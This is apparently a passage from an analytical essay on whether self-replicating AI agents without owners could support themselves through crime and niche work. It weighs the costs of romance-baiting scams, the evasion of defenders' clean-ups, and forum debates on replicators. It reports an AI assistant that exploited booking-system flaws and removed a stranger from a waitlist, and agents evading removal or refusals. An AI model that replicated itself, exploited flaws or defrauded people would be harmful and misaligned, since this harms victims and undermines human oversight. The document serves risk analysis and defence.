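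An incident in Australia shows that an AI agent will exploit targets too small to interest a professional criminal. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), a man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. It found a flaw in the booking system and booked classes months beyond the normal limit. When he later asked it to move him up a waitlist, it used another flaw to remove a stranger. But this assistant had an owner, and an agent that had to pay for its own tokens couldn't have done so with a place in a fitness class.

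### Unfamiliar devices

Ordinary malware works only on the systems its author prepared it for, which leaves out uncommon devices. Experiments such as the adaptive worm and Anthropic's household-device study provide good evidence that agents can cope with more variety. Carlini and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet one set of instructions for altering five differently built web applications. It altered all five correctly but failed to restart one.

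The evidence that agents could make money from rare devices is much weaker. Criminals mostly use hijacked household devices for their internet connections, because every such device has one. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a model could work out what else a particular device offers, but they didn't test this. Unless an agent finds something more valuable on a rare device, that device is worth no more to it than a common one. The agent would also find it harder to use what it learned on one rare device to capture the next.

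### Long, patient schemes

In romance-baiting, a fraudster befriends someone online over weeks or months, then persuades them to put money into a fake investment. The scam takes so much conversation that it looks ideal for the labour-cost argument. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these scams, most of them victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 staff, 87% spent their time finding people and winning their trust, which is mostly scripted text work.

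Gressel and colleagues also compared an AI agent with human operators. For a week, 22 volunteers chatted with two partners, one the AI agent and one a human operator, believing both were people. At the end, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded 46% and the human operators 18%, a difference of six people. The volunteers reported trusting the agent more. This is limited evidence because the sample was small, the two partners recommended different apps, and the human operators had only six hours of training.

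But the need for human labour hasn't kept criminals out of this business. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers still cost less than a model. All 34 people interviewed about AI said their operation used ChatGPT every day. Senior staff still took over when it was time to get the money. An agent without an owner would have to compete with gangs that already have the models, the fake investment sites and the money launderers.

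The gangs' workers do quickly drop people who have little money, keep doubting them or rarely reply. Suppose an agent exchanges 50 messages a day with such a person for a month and reads 3,000 tokens of history before each reply. At 50 cents per million tokens, that reading costs about $2.25. These people could be an unexploited niche if the agent took more than that from each of them on average, after its other costs. No study has measured how much they would lose, and the gangs drop them because they expect to get little or nothing from them.

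### Owners can use the same models

Cheap AI opens these opportunities to everyone at once. A criminal can have his own agents send tailored messages or search obscure software, and a business can have its agents do dollar jobs. The gap that cheap AI creates should therefore fill before agents without owners arrive. I.e., if an attempt earns v on average and its tokens cost t, then

an owner profits when v > t + s

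a replicator population grows when v > t + h

where s is what the owner needs for supervision, risk and profit, and h is what the population spends on replacing lost copies and coping without a legal identity. As tokens get cheaper, the opportunity opens first to whichever has the lower extra cost.

Suppose an attempt earns $5, s is $1 and h is $3. Owners can start when the tokens cost less than $4, and replicators only when they cost less than $2. If token prices fall thirteenfold a year, owners have a head start of about three months, which may be more time than they need. In the smart-contract study by Xiao and colleagues, a real attacker exploited one of the two new flaws four days after the agents had found it.

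Human criminals and businesses are already using AI to hack and to find security flaws. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes criminals using AI to hack in the summer of 2025, while the company XBOW used it to report more than 1,000 new flaws in a few months. Earlier that year, according to the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, someone on a hacking forum claimed to be selling access to 20 million OpenAI accounts. The best tools also spread quickly. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues expected models as good at exploiting flaws as Claude Mythos Preview to be widely available within six to twelve months.

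AI also turns more people into competitors. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts generally estimate that AI increases the number of attacks, partly because people will attempt them who otherwise would not have. But criminals don't seem to have looked far for new opportunities yet. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that they often add AI to old methods. As long as that continues, some of the more unusual niches may stay open.

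### Fear, profit and the freedom to stop

The replies to this objection all depend on owners needing something that a replicator doesn't. Most obviously, a person can go to prison. *Root Cause*, an essay on AI agents and cybercrime, suggests that fear of arrest will not deter agents as easily as it deters people. In the example, if that fear raised s from $1 to $4, the opportunity would open to replicators first. Replicators would also be at less of a disadvantage in crime than in lawful work, because human criminals can't sue their customers or use their real names either.

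Fear of arrest probably matters less than this suggests. Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that police catch fewer than 0.05% of the people behind romance-baiting. Even if a criminal would pay $500,000 to avoid arrest, a 0.05% chance of it costs him only $250 on average, spread over thousands of attempts. Many more people stay out of crime because they think it is wrong, but one unscrupulous owner can fill a niche alone by running a thousand agents. Agents may also refuse to commit crimes. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* reports that his agent is so passive that it keeps asking for permission, and he doubts that he could get the commercial model behind it to support itself by crime. A replicator could avoid this problem by using an open-weight model retrained not to refuse.

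Owners also want a profit, while a replicator needs to earn only enough to replace the copies it loses. Owners leave when an opportunity pays less than their other options, and agents without better options could survive on what remains. Such agents could also keep running after an owner dies, loses interest or goes to prison, much as the Conficker worm ran for years after its creators abandoned it.

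As with paid work, an owner who can run thousands of similar attempts needs to earn very little from each, so these leftover opportunities are substantial only where a person must decide separately about each target.

But agents that can live without an owner must be able to make those decisions themselves, and an owner's agents could then make them too. The progress that makes replicators possible therefore also lowers s. This is the most serious problem for the labour-cost argument, because it shrinks the advantage at about the time a replicator could use it. Owners would still need to notice opportunities, but they could ask their agents to look for them.

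### What the forums expect

Writers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, have argued about these niches in more detail than most academic papers have. *The Inevitable Evolution of AI Agents* argues that an agent that earns more than it spends can survive, that surviving agents can replicate, and that replicators will evolve and spread into every economic niche. A later essay, *Personality Self-Replicators*, credits it with describing the danger of agents that copy themselves without copying a model.

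Its main example is an imaginary Agent A, which starts with $50, earns $40 by building a web page and spends $30 on tokens. Once it has saved enough, it sets up a copy with another $50, as its creator instructed. Within six months, thousands of its descendants have saturated the freelance market, and some survive by selling their own software or cheating clients.

The essay presents this as a parable, but the numbers show where its argument is weakest. At a profit of $10 a job, a copy has to complete five jobs to pay for the next copy, so if copies average fewer than five jobs, the population dies out even though every job is profitable. The essay also assumes that the descendants find new niches when the old market fills up, which is the point in dispute.

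*The Next Ecology*, written after the attack on Hugging Face, treats coordination as more important than intelligence. It argues that current agents are superhuman at recruiting one another and working without rest. The essay accepts that running a leading model takes about a million dollars' worth of GPUs, but expects models to copy their own weights by the end of 2027, a date based partly on an AI forecasting tool's answer. The attack is good evidence that agents can coordinate, but not that they can support themselves, because OpenAI was paying for the computing power.

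*Personality Self-Replicators* and its comments contain the most specific claims about niches. Its author, eggsyntax, expects some niches to be open to light replicators but closed to those that carry a model. The hardware requirements support this, but nobody has tested the two kinds against each other.

One commenter expects the first replicators to produce many cheap offspring, which would almost immediately fill any niche that can support them, along with the neighbouring niches. In his example, a parent could give one child enough money for 500 million tokens or give 100 children enough for 5 million each. Splitting the money protects the family if someone tricks one child out of its share, but it works only if a child can start earning within 5 million tokens. If that takes 10 million, all 100 will fail, while a single child with all the money might have succeeded.

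The same commenter argues that the longer a niche stays empty, the faster and further the first successful replicator will spread. He therefore thinks a few incompetent replicators might be useful, because they would use up some of the easy money. The break-even rule supports his argument when resources accumulate. With the earlier values of r = 1, K = 10 and m = 0.2, a population doubles in about 1.1 days if 50 of every thousand machines are free, and in about 5.2 days if only 5 are.

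But some resources don't accumulate. A freelance job that nobody takes today usually disappears, and the more valuable of the two smart-contract flaws lost most of its value between June and October. People who own agents will also use up easy money, so nobody has to tolerate replicators for that purpose.

He also suggests that most replicators might be good to have around. Crime is a small part of the economy compared with trade that benefits both sides, so most replicators would presumably live by trading. No experiment supports this, and the size of the economy is a poor guide to how much of it is unexploited. An agent without a legal identity is at its greatest disadvantage in lawful work, where owners have no reason to fear arrest. Replicators might therefore be more common in crime than its share of the economy suggests.

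Another commenter doubted that small cryptocurrency scams could pay for the expensive models that agents needed in early 2026, but expected the danger to become more serious within six to nine months, as open-weight models caught up. The commenter who expected cheap offspring gave a 50% chance of seeing such replicators by the end of 2026. In early December there was still no public record of an agent that paid all its own costs.

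### Would a population adapt?

Even if the first agents are poorly suited to their niche, their descendants might fit it better, depending partly on what they inherit. A harness replicator passes on its instructions and notes. A weight-based replicator also passes on its model, usually unchanged because retraining takes much more computing power than copying.

Unlike most animals, agents can pass on what they learn during their lives and copy useful notes from unrelated agents. Experiments support this part of the argument. In Anthropic's household-device study, notes from earlier copies helped the small models, although the task was technical and repeated, and had a clear result. Spore.fun's agents also varied and reproduced, but later generations had fewer offspring.

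A harness replicator can copy its files exactly, but it passes on its behaviour less reliably, because the same instructions may produce different behaviour in a different model. When a provider replaces its model, every copy that uses it may change at once. Exact copying also produces little variety, so most differences have to come from agents editing their own files or choosing different models.

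Selection alone would often be slow. Suppose one copy in a thousand has a trait that makes it last twelve days on average instead of ten, and all copies reproduce equally fast. Copies with the trait would need more than a year to make up half the population. If the trait raised the average life from five days to twenty, they would need about a month and a half.

Defenders can make selection much faster. For example, a clean-up might remove 99% of ordinary copies but only half of a resistant kind that starts as one copy in 10,000. The resistant kind would then make up 0.5% of the survivors after one clean-up, 20% after two and 93% after three. The commenter who discussed offspring that take few resources to produce compares this to antibiotic resistance and warns against any measure that reduces the population without eliminating it. That warning goes too far, because a population that defenders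 leave alone also grows and produces new variants, and a small population of near-identical copies may contain no resistant ones. Still, the example is a good reason for defenders to vary how they remove copies.

An agent can also redesign itself on purpose, and *The Next Ecology* predicts that models will experiment on their own copies to find out which do best. This would greatly speed up adaptation, but the agents would still need evidence that a change works. They would need about 8,000 attempts with each of the old and new instructions to reliably detect an increase in the success rate from 5% to 6%. Those attempts would cost about $20,000 in total at $1.22 each, the cost of examining one smart contract in Xiao and colleagues' study. Detecting an increase from 5% to 20% would take only about 80 attempts with each.

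Deliberate redesign would therefore find large improvements quickly and often miss small ones. Current models are poor judges of their own work, so an agent might send every copy a harmful change. Testing the change on a few copies first would limit the damage, and the version that replicated more would then become more common through selection. eggsyntax expects redesign and selection to work together but notes that many evolving lineages die out anyway. No published experiment has let a population of agents adapt for many generations while defenders adapted too.

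An agent's improvements are also unusually easy to copy. Its instructions and notes are ordinary text, so anyone who captures an agent can read them. A defender can find out what the population has learned about avoiding removal, and a criminal can give the same notes to his own agents.
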